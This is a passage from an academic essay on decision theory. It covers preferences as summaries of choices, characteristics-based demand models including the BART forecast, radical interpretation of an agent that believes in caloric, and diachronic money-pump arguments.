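In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma (2021) offers a way to treat preferences as summaries of choices without giving up the reasons behind them. She imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. The flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist who models her as choosing between "coffee" and "tea" will find her choices inconsistent. To get a consistent ranking, the theorist has to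 describe the options in detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, how late she is running and how much coffee is left. So the preferences in decision theory concern detailed outcomes, while the attitudes that explain her behaviour concern simple things like the taste of coffee.

Thoma argues that we can infer an agent's simple attitudes from a pattern of choices between detailed outcomes. If she drinks tea on the day she has a meeting, for example, the meeting stands out as a possible reason. Treating her detailed preferences as mental states wouldn't make this inference safer, because such a preference can't explain a choice that goes against it, and a choice that fits it is equally good evidence of the attitudes behind it. Detailed preferences also don't explain much on their own. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether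 the new card is prettier or completes a set.

Requiring mental preferences over detailed outcomes also excludes many ordinary choosers. A sleepy person may make coffee with only the taste in mind, and never form an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late and there is enough left". Their choices are still consistent, because they would have stopped to think if there had been a meeting. Thoma allows that the person may do some weighing, perhaps unconsciously, but thinks it can end in a choice without first producing a preference. She therefore recommends the behavioural interpretation even to people who want to know an agent's reasons. She extends the argument to utilities because they attach to the same detailed outcomes.

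Thoma's argument is persuasive about choices an agent has already made. With a new option, there is no choice to observe yet, so the agent's reported considered judgement may be the best evidence available. Her argument leaves room for such reports because the simple attitudes are mental states on her view too. Although Thoma criticises Dietrich and List's mentalism about preferences, she agrees with them that attitudes to features of the options explain choices. We also need these attitudes to rank new options, since the same liking for the taste of coffee applies to a brand the agent has never tried.

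Someone who thinks that utilities only represent preferences, and even that preferences are only dispositions to choose, can therefore still use the whole mechanism if they accept that attitudes to properties are real. Accepting this doesn't commit them to realism about utilities, because a weighing relation only orders combinations of properties and has no scale.

A stricter version of the representational reading allows less. It holds that an agent's attitudes are nothing more than its dispositions to choose. Its defenders can still build a weighing relation from old choices and use it to forecast new ones. When two weighing relations fit the old choices equally well, as with the voter, they can pick the simpler one. But they can't say that either correctly describes what the voter cared about all along, unless the voter was already disposed to choose for or against a candidate who is both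 young and experienced. Such a disposition would settle the voter's preference, and the weighing relation would only be a way of guessing it. Without one, the forecast may still come true, but the voter had no earlier preference that it could have correctly described.

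## Predict choices of new goods from their characteristics

A weighing relation can rank a healthy cake above a sweet one, but it doesn't give the rate at which the agent would trade health for sweetness. Economists need such rates to forecast demand for new goods. They describe each good by its characteristics, which are measurable features such as travel time or fat content. They estimate from past choices how much people value each characteristic, then apply those values to the new good. This method has been tested on real new options more than any other proposal for valuing options that nobody foresaw.

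### Lancaster's table

In the traditional theory of demand, utility depends directly on the quantities of goods a consumer buys. A new good adds a variable to the utility function, so the old function cannot be used to predict choices of that good. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted 1976), Lancaster assumes instead that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers have preferences over the characteristics, not the goods. In *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005) trace this idea to a 1956 paper by the economist Terence Gorman, who was interested in the quality of eggs.

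The model needs a table B with a row for each characteristic and a column for each good. If x lists the quantities of goods a consumer buys, the amounts of the characteristics are

y = Bx,

and the consumer chooses x to make U(y) as large as the budget allows. Polisson (2011), in *Goods versus Characteristics*, uses this table for a pint of British milk:

| | Whole | Semi-skimmed | Skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
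| "Milkiness" (pints) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fat (grams) | 20.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

"Milkiness" covers everything all milk has in common, such as water and calcium. If a dairy launches a milk with 15 grams of fat per pint, this adds a column to the table but leaves the rows and the function U unchanged. A consumer could already get the same characteristics by mixing 0.49 pints of whole milk with 0.51 pints of semi-skimmed, so the new milk must be worth as much as that mixture.

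We can also work out what a household would pay for the new milk. In Polisson's data, whole and semi-skimmed milk each cost about 31p a pint. If a household buys both, the values it puts on milkiness and fat must add up to 31p for each, which is possible only if a pint of milkiness is worth 31p and an extra gram of fat is worth nothing. The household should then pay up to 31p for the new milk, and it should not buy skimmed milk, which costs about 32p.

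A milk with 30 grams of fat would be harder to value, because no mixture of the old kinds has that much fat per pint. U still assigns it a utility, but the household's past purchases may not reveal that utility. To estimate it, we would have to assume that U continues beyond the old range in the same way as within it.

### From characteristics to market shares

A commuter can't mix half a car journey with half a bus journey. Lancaster (1990), in *The Economics of Product Variety*, calls such goods "noncombinable". Each person chooses one, and people choose differently, so economists forecast the share who will choose each.

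The economist Daniel McFadden developed the standard model for this. In McFadden (2002), *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, he recalls starting from the observation that when tastes vary, self-interest leads some people to one option and some to another. Each person's utility for an option has a common part V, calculated from its characteristics, and a personal part that the economist treats as random. If the personal parts are independent and follow a certain bell-like distribution, the share of people who choose option i is

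exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ), summed over all the options j.

This is the multinomial logit model. Suppose each minute of travel contributes −0.1 to V and each unit of fare −0.5, so people will pay one unit to save five minutes. A car trip that takes 30 minutes and costs 4 scores −5, and a bus trip that takes 50 minutes and costs 2 scores −6. The formula predicts that about 73% of travellers will take the car and 27% the bus.

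If a railway opens with a journey of 35 minutes and a fare of 3, it also scores −5. Nobody has chosen it yet, but the formula predicts shares of about 42% for the car, 42% for the railway and 16% for the bus.

The forecast depends on both weights, and the old split of 73 to 27 isn't enough to determine them. Weights of −0.15 per minute and −1 per unit of fare produce the same split but predict a 48% share for the railway. Separating the weights requires data on travellers whose options differ in other ways, such as people for whom the bus is both slow and expensive. This was one reason for McFadden to study individuals. Planners at the time used "gravity models", which added up trips between zones of a city and so lost the connection between people's circumstances and their choices.

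### The repainted bus

If the bus company in the earlier car and bus example paints half its buses a different colour, and we enter the repainted bus as a third option, the new option scores −6 like the original bus. The car's predicted share falls from 73% to 58%, and the two kinds of bus get 21% each, although nothing that matters to travellers has changed.

The error comes from assuming that the personal parts of utility are independent across options. Someone who dislikes buses for reasons outside the table will dislike them in either colour. But in the logit formula, the ratio of two options' shares depends only on those two options, so the car must keep 2.7 times the share of the original bus, whatever else becomes available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

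Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between probabilities fixed, fails in the same way. The repainted bus splits the old option "bus", just as the Stonehenge engraving splits "tails". In both cases someone has to notice the split before applying the formula.

One remedy is to model the choice in two steps, first between car and public transport, and then between kinds of public transport. If public transport is valued only as highly as its best option, repainting a bus doesn't affect the first step and the car keeps its 73%. But the modeller has to decide which options belong together, and the list of times and fares doesn't determine that.

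### The BART forecast

McFadden wanted to know whether the logit model could forecast demand for a new way to travel. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway, was then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, then interviewed people again in 1975, when BART was running. According to McFadden, the official forecast put BART's share of work trips at about 15%, the team's models predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

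The detailed results, in Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), are less impressive. Train, who worked on the models at Berkeley, estimated a logit model from 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. The model included the cost of each trip relative to the worker's wage, the time spent riding, walking and waiting, and facts about the household, such as the number of cars per driver. A minute of walking carried the same weight as a cost of 2.4 minutes' pay.

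Train could calculate BART's travel times, but his model also had a constant for each way of travelling, which stood for everything he hadn't measured, such as comfort or safety. Nobody could estimate a constant for BART before it opened, so he used the constant for driving to a bus for people who would drive to BART, and the constant for walking to a bus for those who would reach BART on foot or by bus. The table compares his forecast with the choices roughly 635 workers made after BART opened. For the last two columns, he removed the option of walking to BART and the four people who had chosen it.

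| | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Forecast without walkers to BART (%) | Actual without walkers to BART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, by car or bus | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The last two columns match McFadden's published percentages for every mode, so the famous figures of 6.3% and 6.2% seem to leave out everyone who walked to BART. With walkers included, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, and the actual share was 6.8%. This overestimate of about 80% is not much better than BART's own forecast. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

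Removing the walkers was a reasonable way to find out what had gone wrong, but Train could do it only because he already knew where the forecast had failed. He considered three explanations.

The first was the repainted-bus problem, since the logit model treated five kinds of public transport as independent options. Train tried two models that split the choice into two steps. They overestimated public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model, so this problem accounted for at most a small part of the error.

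Train then asked whether BART differed from buses in ways that mattered to passengers. Perhaps they minded a minute on a comfortable train less than a minute on a bus, or minded walking more if it was through a station car park. He tested four such differences on the data collected after BART opened, and none was statistically significant. But when he estimated a constant for walking to BART, it was well below the one he had borrowed. Something that the model's characteristics didn't include put people off walking to BART.

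The data also contained a mistake. To describe the bus network of 1975, the team had started from a plan for 1980 and deleted the lines that did not yet exist, but had not lengthened the walks to the remaining stops. This made buses look more convenient than they were and probably explains why the forecast for buses was too high even without the walkers.

McFadden admits the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. He thinks economists have since learned to do much better by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. As with the gamble offered to the traveller, this works only if the interviewer can describe the new option in terms people already understand.

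### Do purchases fit the model?

BART tested a forecast made with particular weights and a particular formula. A more general test is whether people's purchases fit any utility function defined on characteristics. Wierenga, in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, points out two consequences of Lancaster's model that don't depend on the form of the utility function. The model predicts that consumers won't buy a good if a mixture of other goods gives more of every characteristic for the same money, and that they won't buy more kinds of good than there are relevant characteristics.

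The second rule has exceptions when the values of the characteristics add up exactly to the prices. For example, a household that buys all three kinds of milk violates the model if skimmed costs 32p and the other two cost 31p, because no values for milkiness and fat add up to all three prices. If skimmed milk also cost 31p, the purchase would be consistent with the model.

Blow and colleagues turned this reasoning into a complete test, which checks whether any well-behaved utility function on the characteristics could have produced a household's purchases. Polisson applied it to the milk that 5,648 British households bought over a year. About 90% passed the corresponding test for the traditional model, in which households have preferences over the milks themselves, but only 52% passed the test for characteristics. Polisson had to estimate the prices of milks that a household didn't buy, and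 ignoring those prices raises the figures to 98% and 88%.

The characteristics model could not have done better than the traditional model on this measure, because any utility function on characteristics is also a utility function on goods. But it rules out more possible purchases, so to compare the models fairly, Polisson subtracted from each model's pass rate the proportion of possible purchases that the model allows. The characteristics model then scored 0.52 and the traditional model 0.04.

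Nearly all of the characteristics model's advantage came from the rule against buying too many kinds of milk. When Polisson adjusted for this rule, the traditional model came out slightly ahead, by 0.007. So the purchases give little reason to think that the households cared about fat and milkiness. Another model that limited the number of milks in a different way might have fitted as well. This is only one market, and milks differ in few respects, but the result is a reason not to infer from a good fit that we have found the right characteristics.

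Blow and colleagues prove that if a household fails the test but its purchases fit the traditional model, adding some set of unobserved characteristics will make them fit the characteristics model too. In the extreme case, each good has a characteristic of its own. Such a characteristic resembles Dietrich and List's property of being a particular option in a particular context, and is just as useless for prediction. We can calculate how much hidden quality the old milks must have had, but we can't do this for a new milk until people start buying it.

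Wierenga's objection concerns the table itself. Lancaster assumed that all consumers see the same characteristics in the same goods. Wierenga replies that people choose by the characteristics they perceive, which advertising and education can change. His study asked 300 Dutch housewives to rate 15 vegetables, including for iron and vitamin C, and to spend 15 guilders on vegetables for a week. He also allowed for a taste for variety as such, by giving a shopper the utility

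w · U(y) + (1 − w) · V(x),

where V measures how varied the purchases are and w is the weight on characteristics. Someone with a low w will try a new vegetable because it is new, whatever is in it. A table of nutrients can't predict that, although one could count novelty as a characteristic for as long as it lasts.

### Valuing a good after its launch

Once people have started to buy a new good, economists can estimate what it was worth to them. In the logit model, the average gain from a new option is the increase in

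ln Σ exp(Vⱼ),

divided by the weight on a unit of money. The railway in the earlier example is worth about 1.1 units of fare per trip to the average traveller. By the same formula, the repainted bus is worth nearly 0.5. The model credits a coat of paint with over 40% of the value of a railway, because every new option gives each traveller another random personal taste, and some travellers are bound to draw a high one.

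In the two-step model where public transport counts only as much as its best option, the repainted bus is worth nothing. So a new good's estimated value can depend heavily on how the model relates it to the old ones, even after people have chosen it.

These estimates also serve a different purpose from McFadden's. He wanted to predict what people would choose once they had a new option. An economist who values a good after its launch uses the choices people have made to work out what the good was worth, as Karni and Vierø would derive an agent's new utilities from its new preferences.

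### Characteristics from text and images

The BART forecast was less accurate because nobody had measured what walkers disliked. Neural networks can partly solve this problem for goods sold with a description and a photograph. A network already trained for other purposes can convert the text and the image into lists of numbers, which economists can use as characteristics in a logit model.

This makes it easier to fill in a column, because a new product has a photograph and a description before anyone has bought it. Two products that differ only in colour should get similar numbers, so the model can treat a repainted bus as nearly the same product. But the weights still come from old choices. If none of the old products had a certain feature, the network may detect it, but those choices give no evidence of how much people want it.

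### New columns and new rows

Lancaster's method suits the traveller who discovers that a bus can be abandoned. Suppose the old utilities of −1 and −2 stood for arriving 10 and 20 minutes late, and each further minute lowers utility by the same amount. If being stranded means arriving 40 minutes late, its utility is −4, the expected utility of the bus is −0.4 + (0.2 × −4) = −1.2, and the traveller should walk. A value per minute can place a new outcome below the worst old one, which De Blanc's averages could never do. But it assumes that the fortieth minute matters as much as the tenth, which the old choices could not have tested.

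The calculation also assumes that only lateness matters. If the traveller minds the dark road, we are in the same position as Train when he borrowed the constant for buses. The discovery may change the weights too. A commuter who finds that they can read on the railway may stop minding long journeys, and weights estimated from years of driving would then underestimate how often they use the railway.

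Economists can use the method without deciding what utilities are. McFadden expects forecasts based on self-interest to be roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting plainly against their interests, whether or not they calculate anything. On that view, the −0.1 per minute summarises the effect of the rules. A realist may hope that it measures a real dislike of travelling, which would be a better reason to expect it to carry over to a railway. On either reading, economists would have used the bus constant for BART and been wrong about the walkers.

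Forecasts of BART use were possible because cars, buses and BART could all be described in minutes and money. BART was a new option with familiar characteristics, whereas an ontology change may replace the characteristics themselves. The temperature agent, for example, values temperature but must now evaluate quantum states. Physicists know how to work out temperature from quantum states, so an agent that learned their method could keep using its old values.

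Some characteristics have no clear successor in the new ontology. An eighteenth-century chemist might have chosen fuels for their phlogiston, the substance that things were supposed to give off when they burned. After the discovery of oxygen, the chemist could no longer list phlogiston as a characteristic of any fuel. The chemist could switch to heat per kilogram, or to how little ash a fuel leaves. Both measures might have given the old ranking for every fuel in the shop, but they could still give different rankings once a new fuel was added.

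## Interpret the agent afresh after its beliefs change

We can't tell from the chemist's purchases whether the chemist cared about heat or ash. We could instead ask which wants and beliefs make the best sense of everything the chemist has done and would do in other circumstances. Philosophers call this radical interpretation when the interpreter starts with no knowledge of what the agent thinks, wants or means.

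### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, what has happened to him, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From these facts we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis uses this imagined interpreter to ask how far the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind. He isn't offering a method to psychologists, who never have so much data.

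Of Lewis's six principles, four concern language. The other two do most of the work on beliefs and desires:

- Rationalisation: Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could move at a given moment, the one he chooses should have the highest expected utility, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him.
- Charity: Karl should believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has led. If we would have made a certain mistake on his evidence, we should ascribe that mistake to him. His basic values should be roughly ours, though he may have learned to like raw eel.

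Rationalisation alone restricts only the combination of beliefs and desires, as with Guala's two diners. Charity helps because we know what Karl has seen and heard. If he waves his arm after seeing a friend but no wasp, he is more likely to be greeting the friend than driving off a wasp. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then what his sentences mean.

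The philosopher Donald Davidson gave language a larger role. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, his evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, and in what circumstances. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) describes two stages of interpretation. In the first, the interpreter watches the speaker choose between sentences the interpreter doesn't yet understand. From the pattern of choices, the interpreter identifies an expression for "not both" and can use it to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's decision theory to measure how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and wants it to be true. In the second stage, the interpreter assigns meanings that make as many as possible of the speaker's accepted sentences true.

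### Caloric in the vessel

Suppose that around 1790 an agent pays for a fire to keep a vessel warm. Like many chemists of the time, it thinks heat is a fluid, caloric, which flows from the fire into the vessel. By Charity, we should ascribe this belief to the agent, because we would probably have held it on the same evidence. But all the agent's past choices are consistent with wanting either a warm vessel or caloric in the vessel.

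Suppose the agent is 90% sure that caloric exists, and certain that the fire will warm the vessel either way. The fire itself has a disutility of 2. On the first account, a warm vessel is worth 9. On the second, a vessel full of caloric is worth 10 and warmth in itself is worth nothing.

| | Wants the vessel warm | Wants caloric in the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | 9 | 10 |
| Probability of the result with a fire | 1 | 0.9 |
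| Score of lighting the fire | 9 − 2 = 7 | (0.9 × 10) − 2 = 7 |
| Score after learning that there is no caloric | 9 − 2 = 7 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Any act that warms the vessel with probability p is worth 9p on both accounts, before costs. So we can't tell the two accounts apart by watching the agent buy fuel, lids and blankets. When it learns that there is no caloric, we should expect it to keep buying them if it wanted warmth and to stop if it wanted caloric.

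Asking the agent what it wants may not help. Whenever the vessel is full of caloric, it is also warm, so by Jeffrey's formula an agent that cares only about warmth gives "the vessel is full of caloric" a desirability of 9 and could sincerely say that it wants caloric in the vessel. The two accounts disagree only about the agent's basic values.

Davidson's method also has trouble interpreting the agent's words. The agent accepts "there is caloric in the vessel" whenever the vessel is warm, so an interpreter trying to maximise truth might take "caloric" to mean heat. On that interpretation, the agent never had a false belief about what was in the vessel. But its sentence "caloric is a fluid" is then false, and so is "there is no caloric", which it later says beside a hot vessel. How we interpret its early words therefore depends on whether we count its later ones as evidence.

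### Choices that would separate the two accounts

We could test the agent before the discovery. Believers in caloric knew that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, and explained this by saying the caloric had combined with the water. We could fill the vessel with ice at its melting point and offer the agent just enough fire to melt it. The agent would believe that the fire would add caloric to the vessel without making it warmer. If the agent has no use for the water, it should pay for the fire only if it wants caloric.

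Or we could offer the agent a free fire that someone will light only if caloric turns out not to exist. This offer is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to an agent that wants warmth and nothing to one that wants caloric. But the offer itself may change what the agent believes. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) gives the example of a cyclist who meets another cyclist head-on in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes, and would rather continue than stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he may infer that the other cyclist can't either, and so stop, even though he originally preferred continuing to stopping. An agent offered a fire on the condition that caloric doesn't exist may likewise wonder why we are offering it, and change its beliefs about caloric.

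In Lewis's later work, having a desire is partly a matter of how the agent would respond to other evidence. On Elliott's reconstruction, a probability function P and a utility function U fit an agent's state only if, for any evidence e it might receive, the agent would then maximise expected utility according to U and P conditional on e. Karl can be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he did. Similarly, an agent that would keep the fire burning after learning the truth about heat already wants warmth, even if it never learns that truth.

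P and U are defined over all possible worlds, including those the agent has never thought of, so an ontology change leaves no gap in U. But the interpreter can find the values of U for unfamiliar worlds only if there is something the agent would do on learning about them. If the temperature agent would stop when it learned quantum physics, its behaviour would give no reason to assign one quantum state a higher utility than another. The formula also fails for an agent that was certain that caloric existed, because it had no probabilities conditional on caloric not existing.

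The two accounts differ even if nobody tests the caloric agent, as long as there is a fact about what it would have done. Suppose there isn't, because whether it would keep the fire depends on trivial details of how the news arrives. Lewis then relies on a presumption about reasonable ends. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Most people have ordinary reasons to want a warm vessel, whereas wanting an invisible fluid in it for its own sake is closer to craving mud. So the presumption favours interpreting the agent as wanting warmth, though it could mislead us about an experimenter who really was collecting caloric.

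If the accounts still tie, Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls the agent's attitudes indeterminate wherever the accounts conflict. He allows us to ascribe only what the best interpretations agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns. Neither policy gives us a forecast here. On both accounts, the agent preferred a warm vessel full of caloric to a cold one without it, but this doesn't settle how it valued warm vessels without caloric, which are now the only warm ones. If we ascribe everything, warmth without caloric is worth both 9 and 0. It seems better to say that the agent had no preference about warm vessels without caloric until it formed one.

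### Carrying an interpretation across the discovery

One option is to interpret the agent separately in each period, using only her experiences and dispositions at that time. This allows for real changes of desire. It also avoids a strange result that Pautz describes in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*. Throughout Sally's life, a certain brain state has occurred when she saw lions and has made her run away. Once, late in life, a pebble causes that state and she reaches for the pebble. If we interpret the state by its usual role, she secretly believes for a moment that a lion is present, which seems wrong. She has no such belief if we interpret her as she is at that moment.

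However, if we interpret the agent separately before and after the discovery, we may report changes that never happened. If we rely only on its actual choices, we might take the agent at its word before the discovery and say that it wanted caloric. If it keeps paying afterwards, we would say that it wants warmth, and so report a change of desire even if it never cared about caloric. If it lets the fire go out, we can't tell whether it has lost a desire or still has one that nothing can satisfy.

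Another option is to interpret the agent's whole life at once. In his postscripts, Lewis proposes a single scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. We judge the scheme by how well it works across the agent's life, the lives it might have led, and others of its kind. He compares this to interpreting a mass-produced calculator, in which a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17. If that state does something else in one defective calculator, we still say that the number is in the register, because of what the state does in the other calculators.

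On this approach, later choices are evidence about earlier desires, so if the agent keeps paying after the discovery, it probably wanted warmth all along. But we risk treating a lasting change as a defect. A brain state that guided the agent's talk of caloric for forty years might guide its talk of moving particles for the next five. If we give most weight to the longer period, we would keep ascribing a belief in caloric to an agent that has given it up.

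The remaining option is to choose the interpretation that makes the agent's desires most stable. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice do this by attributing every apparent change of preference to new information. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) examines a strong version of this view from the economist Gary Becker, on which tastes are fixed and the same for everyone. This view usefully constrains the interpreter, who could otherwise explain any behavior by saying that the agent's tastes had changed, and so would have no basis for predicting what the agent will do.

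But stable desires, like motivating properties, can fit almost any behaviour if we make them specific enough. Suppose the agent refused to pay for melting the ice, which suggests that it wanted warmth, but let the fire go out after the discovery. The obvious explanation is that it stopped wanting warmth. To keep its desires stable, we could say instead that it had always wanted warmth produced by caloric. That might be true of a devotee of the caloric theory, but we would want some other evidence of the devotion. Lewis's later model also holds U fixed, and Elliott reports that Lewis listed the fact that basic desires never change among the model's serious oversimplifications. Bradley's most general model allows an agent's information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all to change.

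Interpreting the agent's whole life seems the best default, because it uses the most evidence and still lets us conclude that a desire changed. When two interpretations fit about equally well, stability is a reason to prefer the one on which the agent's desires change less, but it is not a reason to overlook evidence of a change.

### The indeterminacy objection

So far we have assumed that the tests and principles would usually single out one interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on existing decision theories can't expect this. Each theory has at least one of three faults. It leaves the agent's attitudes underdetermined, requires more of the agent's preferences than any real agent satisfies, or needs information the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

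Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether or not a meteorite kills everyone. Bradley has strengthened Jeffrey's theory by adding preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice we could offer would reveal such a preference.

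Without such additions, Jeffrey's theory leaves even the order of an agent's beliefs open. Suppose our agent doesn't care about rain and thinks it has no bearing on whether the vessel will be warm tonight. We set the scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0. Now we multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + 0.2d, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number:

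| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel warm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Vessel cold | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |
| Rain | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

The new probabilities still obey the laws of probability, and the agent still ranks all propositions in the same order, because the new desirability always rises with the old one. But rain is more likely than a warm vessel under the old probabilities and less likely under the new ones. An interpreter who knows only the agent's preferences can't tell which of the two the agent thinks is more likely.

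This indeterminacy differs from the one about caloric because it doesn't affect forecasts of what the agent will prefer after learning something it had thought possible. When the agent learns a fact, Jeffrey's theory ranks each proposition by the old desirability of its conjunction with that fact, and both sets of numbers rank these conjunctions in the same order. Someone who only wants to summarise preferences can therefore ignore the difference between the two sets, although a realist can't. In the caloric case, the rival interpretations give different forecasts. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, but switching scales doesn't change any forecasts, so the comparison doesn't fit here.

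Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Elliott's *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* concludes that choices radically underdetermine both, despite what the representation theorems seem to show. Lewis's interpreter also knows what the agent has seen. If the agent's evidence supports an even chance that the vessel will be warm, the old numbers are better than the new ones. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that this begs the question, since we would have to know how the agent understands its evidence and what it believed beforehand. Elliott answers that we don't have to settle any of these first, because we solve for experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, as we solve simultaneous equations.

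That answers the charge of circularity, but doesn't show that the equations have only one solution. Lewis never stated his principles in full, so nobody can check. In 1974 he declared that a proof that two interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint would show only that some constraint was missing. (He accepted milder indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with a compulsive thief's confused desires.) Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it foolhardy to expect a decision theory that would supply the missing constraint. Lewis may be right, but his declaration does little to help someone choose between two interpretations now.

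He did add the constraint that the contents of beliefs and desires should be reasonably natural. We shouldn't, for example, ascribe a basic desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. This rules out saying that the agent wanted the vessel warm until the discovery and cold thereafter. But the constraint doesn't favour warmth over caloric, because a basic fluid would have been as natural a thing to want as any. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that rival probability functions, like those in the table, need not differ in naturalness.

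The philosopher Robert Williams relies on reasons instead. His book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarized in Williams (2021), starts with perceptions and intentions, whose contents depend on the functions of the sensory and motor systems. On his account, the correct interpretation of the states between them is the one that makes the agent most rational. Facts about which beliefs and actions are justified are a basic ingredient of the theory.

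To illustrate this, Pautz imagines that someone throws a rock at Sally and she moves aside. We could say that she wants to avoid the rock, or that she wants it to hit her, thinks it is flying away, and believes that moving will magically reverse its course. Both interpretations explain the movement, but the first makes her more rational, because she has reasons to avoid pain and to believe that the rock is approaching. The same reasoning suggests that our agent wanted warmth, provided the agent had reasons to want it.

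Hattiangadi has argued that this reply still leaves an agent's beliefs and desires underdetermined. Pautz points out that Williams has less to say about what makes a basic desire reasonable, and suggests that feelings such as pain might give us reasons for desires. Elliott argues that Lewis expected people to be only rational enough, not as rational as possible, and that we should avoid interpretations that make them too sensible. An agent may really have been foolish enough to want caloric for its own sake. Williams acknowledges that to interpret aliens we would need an account of alien rationality, which we don't have. We would have the same problem with a machine that has no use for warmth and feels no pain.

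### Whether interpretation makes desires real

Someone can interpret agents without adopting the representational reading, though Maher's description of utilities as a device for interpreting preferences may suggest otherwise. Lewis, for example, described himself as "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and took them to be inner states that cause behaviour. He did think that we assign contents to these states much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of how they relate to one another.

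Other interpretationists are harder to classify as realists or anti-realists. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find hints of anti-realism in Davidson, and they describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett as projecting beliefs and desires onto what is fundamentally a physical system. They argue that anyone who wants interpretation to reveal what people really believe and want can't treat utilities as mere "as if" descriptions.

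The position therefore depends on whether we interpret the agent as a whole or its separate inner states. If we assign attitudes to the whole agent on the basis of its experiences and dispositions, two machines that respond alike to everything have the same desires, even if one calculates its responses and the other looks them up in a table. This is close to the representational reading, although the pattern we summarise includes responses to evidence as well as preferences. Williams doesn't want to count the look-up machine as having attitudes, so he assigns them to separate inner states according to the part each plays in the agent's life. Pautz worries that this also excludes a thinker whose neural network doesn't divide into such states.

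A state-based interpreter would look for the inner state that made the caloric agent pay for the fire before the discovery, and check whether the same state makes it pay afterwards. If it does, that is evidence that the desire survived, even if the agent used to call it a desire for caloric. An interpreter who assigns attitudes directly to the agent could reach the same verdict, but only because the agent kept paying, or would have kept paying.

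## Test the old and new preferences for coherence over time

Suppose that, after learning there is no caloric, the agent lets the fire go out and starts paying someone to keep the vessel cold. Its old and new preferences each satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so any mistake must be in the change from one set to the other. To criticise that change we need a diachronic norm, which links an agent's attitudes at one time to its attitudes at another. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, Doody calls such a norm irreducible if an agent can break it without breaking any requirement on its attitudes at a single time. Under an irreducible norm, the new preferences could be coherent and still not be a legitimate successor to the old ones.

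### A money pump needs a foreseeable reversal

The usual argument for such norms is that agents who break them lose money. Suppose an agent holds B but prefers A, and pays 1 to swap. Later its preference reverses, and it pays 1 to swap back.

| | Agent holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | 0 |
| After the first trade | A | 1 |
| After the reversal and the second trade | B | 2 |

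The agent ends where it began, but 2 poorer. Each trade was a good one by the preferences it had at the time.

A loss from a change in preferences counts against an agent only if the agent could have foreseen it. We don't call people irrational for selling a house and later buying it back at a loss if they had no way of knowing that they would want it again. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a loss that can be foreseen. A customer gets orange juice every morning unless they change the order. Today they would pay 10 cents to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but they know that tomorrow they will pay 10 cents to switch it back. Arntzenius points out that the customer can refuse the first trade, since they can see that it leads to orange juice and a loss of 20 cents. He still finds foreseeable reversals deeply worrying, as he does cyclic preferences, where an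 agent can also avoid the loss by refusing to trade.

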